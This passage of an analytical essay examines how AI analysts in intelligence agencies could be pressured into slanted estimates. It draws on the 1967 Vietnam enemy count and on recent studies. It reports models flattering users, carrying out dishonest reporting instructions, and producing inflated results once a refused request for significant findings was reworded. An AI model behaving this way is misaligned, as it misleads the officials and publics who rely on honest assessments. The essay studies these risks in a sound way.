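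The human teams that favoured tighter policy found slightly more negative effects, though they were no more likely to conclude that the hypothesis was right. The agents' estimates hardly changed, and the small rise in their supportive conclusions could be due to chance. This suggests AI analysts might ignore a hint better than people do, but the comparison is uneven because the agents had only read a sentence about a belief, while the human researchers actually held theirs.

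The explicit instruction changed nearly all of Claude Code's conclusions, although its calculations stayed much the same. Twelve of its 20 plans set no rule in advance for what would count as support, and at least 10 of those ended in a supportive conclusion. The 1967 estimate on Vietnam had a similar fault, since its opening conclusions were more hopeful than the evidence in its body. Codex largely ignored the instruction. No human team received it, so the experiment can't show whether people would have refused.

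Both agents could calculate an answer, which may have helped them ignore the stated belief. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested how much the evidence protects a model's conclusions by giving a model fixed summaries of study results and varying the instructions. When told to look only for weaknesses, the model cast unwarranted doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 reports. When the summary showed that an apparent effect had failed a check, the model reported this correctly in all 120 reports, whatever the instructions, though its tone changed. Another model graded the reports, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a manager who wanted to suppress an unwelcome paper could probably get a harsh critique of it just by asking for one. Files of conflicting intelligence reports seldom contain such a clear check on a conclusion.

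A model should be less able than a human analyst to guess what a leader wants if the agency can keep his views out of the prompt, because a human analyst can't avoid hearing a president's speeches. But the model's training data may include those speeches, and a system that remembers its users can pick up their preferences. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* and found that personal details about users increased the models' emotional agreement with them. The effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing.

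### When an official asks for a particular answer

Human analysts can refuse an improper request, and some evidence suggests they do so more often than models. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people write instructions for reporting die rolls, where higher reports earned the writer more money. They also ran a version about declaring income for tax. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, although refusing could cost them money, while four language models carried out about 60% to 95%.

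All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The human volunteers also had little to lose, since they were strangers working for a small bonus. Colonel Hawkins, who complied in 1967, had far more at stake.

Warnings made the models more honest. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. An agency would have to make its software add this ban automatically, because an official who wanted a false answer probably wouldn't type it himself.

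Officials may be able to get an exaggerated assessment from an AI without asking for anything dishonest. When Köbis and colleagues had people report their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. When people instead had a simple program report the rolls and set its goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. An official could similarly ask a model for a "bolder" draft without specifying what to exaggerate.

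More recent agents refuse some blatant requests. Balani and Panda describe a 2026 study by Asher and colleagues, who asked two coding agents to analyse four political science datasets with little or no real effect. The agents refused a direct request for significant results, calling it scientific misconduct. When the researchers reworded the request as one to report the range of uncertainty, the agents searched through many versions of the analysis and produced inflated results.

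People can fall for a reworded request too, but they remember the first one. An analyst who has just refused to lower a number will be suspicious when her superior asks for "a more conservative approach". If the analyst is a model, the superior can start a new conversation, and unless the system carries over notes, that conversation will contain no record of his first request.

### Replacing those who refuse

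Leaders can replace an uncooperative analyst, but they lose her knowledge. Curlee writes that many experienced officers have left the agencies, and that returning would require a new background investigation and a polygraph test. Switching models is much less disruptive. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) describes agreements that the US Department of War announced on 1 May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The department said having several suppliers would help it avoid depending on one. Having several would also make it easier to drop a model that gave unwelcome answers. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who chose an agent by its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

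Replacing people with models also reduces the number of people who might object. Suppose 20 people work on an estimate, and each has a 10% chance of reporting an improper order to Congress or an inspector general. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If models that make no such reports replace 15 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But fear can have the same effect on an entirely human staff. If a series of firings cut each person's chance of reporting to 2%, the chance that at least one of the 20 would report the order would be about 33%.

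### Running the same file again

An investigator can reset an AI analyst and have it write an estimate again without knowing what the president wanted. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes resetting AI agents and replaying them on altered data to measure how much their search for a result has biased it. The second estimate would be a fair approximation of what the model would have written if it had never known the president's view. Investigators never have this comparison for a human analyst, who can't forget the first estimate or what the president wanted.

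Repeating an analysis also helps show how much its conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. Independent research teams often reach conflicting conclusions from the same data, but organising dozens of teams takes months. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reproduced a similar spread of analyses cheaply with AI. An honest agency could report the whole spread, but a dishonest official could publish only the analysis he liked.

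Using AI for review also has both an advantage and a risk. Four human reviewers who all know what the leader wants can each shift an estimate slightly and together change it a lot, whereas AI reviewers whose prompts do not mention the leader's policy would have less reason to push in one direction. But if the drafting and reviewing models all share one set of standing instructions, a single change to those instructions can bias every stage at once. In a human agency, an order to slant the estimate would have to pass through many people, some of whom might stall or ask for it in writing.

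### Replaying the 1967 count

If MACV had used an AI analyst to count the enemy in Vietnam, the model could have read captured documents as they arrived, and the old guess about the irregulars might have been examined sooner. That improvement would have come from fast reading rather than from resistance to pressure.

The dispute over categories took months of meetings. With an AI analyst, one officer could have settled it with a standing instruction: "Enemy strength means regular forces, administrative services, guerrillas and political cadre." Using MACV's own September figures, the model would then have reported 298,000 instead of 418,000 without inventing a number. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) quotes Elise Annett and James Giordano, who describe military AI systems as "epistemic actors" that determine "which data are viable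 and valuable". In this case, the officer would have decided which data counted, and the system would have applied his decision to every report. The model might have added that the total left out the militia, but the officer could have deleted that sentence.

A blunt order to keep the total under 300,000 might have met a refusal. An instruction to use the lowest well-supported figures would have sounded like ordinary caution, but the lowest figures in Washington's August draft still add up to 431,000. Leaving out the militia brings the total down to 311,000, and a slightly stricter standard of proof could have removed the last 11,000. The officer would therefore have needed to change the categories even if he used the lowest figures.

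A model told to write a text acceptable to both sides might well have compromised, as Carver did. But Carver also reported the ceiling to Helms in a cable, which is part of the reason historians know about it. If a model had been asked only for an agreed text, nothing in its instructions would have prompted it to send such a cable.

If MACV had kept the system's logs, they would have included the instruction about categories, in writing and with a date. Anyone with access could have removed that instruction, rerun the count and seen the total rise by 120,000. Critics in 1967 had no evidence this clear. But evidence of the motive would still have had to come from other sources, as it did in 1967 from Abrams's cable and Hawkins's private remarks.

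Somebody would also have had to suspect the count before looking at the log. Adams suspected it because he had read the captured documents himself, and he pursued the matter until the libel trial ended in 1985. If a model had read them for him, he might never have noticed how many people the count left out. MACV would eventually have replaced the model with a newer one, and neither would have filed a complaint, published an article or testified in court.

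### What agreeable answers do to the reader

An official can grow more confident in a false belief even if he reasons well and everything he reads is true. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that a militia is collapsing. He expects 60% of reports to describe setbacks if it is collapsing, and 30% if it isn't. His AI system shows him ten reports, all about setbacks. If he assumes they are a random sample, each report doubles his odds, and after ten he is 99.9% sure. But if the system chose reports to suit his question, it could have found ten about setbacks whether or not the militia was collapsing, so they should not have changed his estimate. A random ten might have included three about setbacks and seven about recruitment and fresh attacks, which would have lowered his estimate to about 14%.

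In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed mathematically that when an AI system picks examples to fit a user's current theory, each example makes him more confident but on average he gets no closer to the truth. Their model assumes that he updates correctly but does not know how the system picks the examples.

They then tested the idea on 557 people, who tried to work out a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Someone who guessed "each number rises by two" might next see 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules and so doesn't show that the guess is wrong. When the ordinary version of GPT-5.1 chose the examples, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples were random sets that obeyed the rule. The ordinary version also raised people's confidence about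 as much as versions told to be agreeable. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating, so the confidence comparison is less secure.

Only 14.1% of people found the rule when they were shown examples chosen to contradict their guesses. An official may therefore learn more from a fair sample of the reports than from a model told to argue against him.

Warning a policymaker that an AI analyst might be sycophantic may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which perfectly rational users could become dangerously sure of false beliefs even when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic. This could also happen when the chatbot made no false claims.

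However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that using a moderately sycophantic AI made people more accurate on questions with a right answer, apparently because the AI also gave them useful information. Using it also made them more certain on questions with no right answer. An official might therefore learn more about a militia's weapons from such a system and also become more certain that he should attack.

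Human flatterers can mislead leaders in all these ways. But a human analyst who has read the whole file may mention the reports that don't fit, and an official who questions a model alone has nobody to do that.

### Warnings from armed forces

In June 2026 the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, published an article that called AI sycophancy a "severe threat". Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (South China Morning Post) that the article warned that agreeable systems could distort assessments and ignore alternatives to confirm choices commanders had already made. The article listed intelligence assessment among the tasks at risk and blamed sycophancy on the way developers train models on human feedback.

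Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the newspaper leaves out a political cause. Xi Jinping's purges have left only two members on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and an AI system that relies on their reports will repeat the exaggeration "in the guise of automated certainty".

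Lim searched about 57,000 PLA Daily articles on AI, command and party control, published between 2018 and mid-2026. Many discussed poor training data and others false reporting, but none connected the purges to the data that military AI would use. He acknowledges that officers may see the problem but not be free to write about it.

His argument applies less to systems that rely on cameras and other sensors. The Cipher Brief suggests that image-recognition software could have better analyzed the supposed mobile weapons laboratory in Colin Powell's 2003 speech to the United Nations. The software might have helped, but analysts had already explained away satellite images that contradicted Curveball's story.

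Western writers on military AI have worried more about overreliance. Delaporte's *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, and calls for forces to build "cognitive resilience" into their training. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models can undermine users' own thinking. Overreliance makes sycophancy more dangerous, because an officer may get his own opinion back from a machine and trust it more.

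### Would a machine's estimate help to sell a war?

An AI analyst could give a leader much of what he wants from intelligence agencies in Rovner's oversell model, because it would work from files that critics can't see and has no party or career. Users may also mistake its agreement for neutrality. Batista and Griffiths cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues that people rated sycophantic models as less biased.

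Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines*, reviewed in the CIA's journal, describes language models as ideology machines that embed cultural assumptions in their output. Those assumptions are harder for voters to see than an official's party membership.

A leader could also claim that the system had reached the same judgement 1,000 times. In the earlier weapons example, 1,000 runs of the alarmed tasking would give an average of 58% with a standard error of only about 0.3 points. That average would look extremely precise, but it would still be 18 points above the answer to the neutral question, because the runs would all share the same slanted question and would not be independent opinions.

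Many voters could distrust a machine's case for war, or suspect the government chose a model whose output supported its position. An agency's endorsement also carries weight because its officials put their reputations behind it, which a model can't do. No published experiment appears to have compared how much AI and human estimates increase support for a war.

Congress would have a new way to challenge an AI analyst's estimate. If an official avoided a senator's question, as Gabbard did when Ossoff asked about Iran, committee staff could ask the same model, using the same file, provided the administration gave them access to both.
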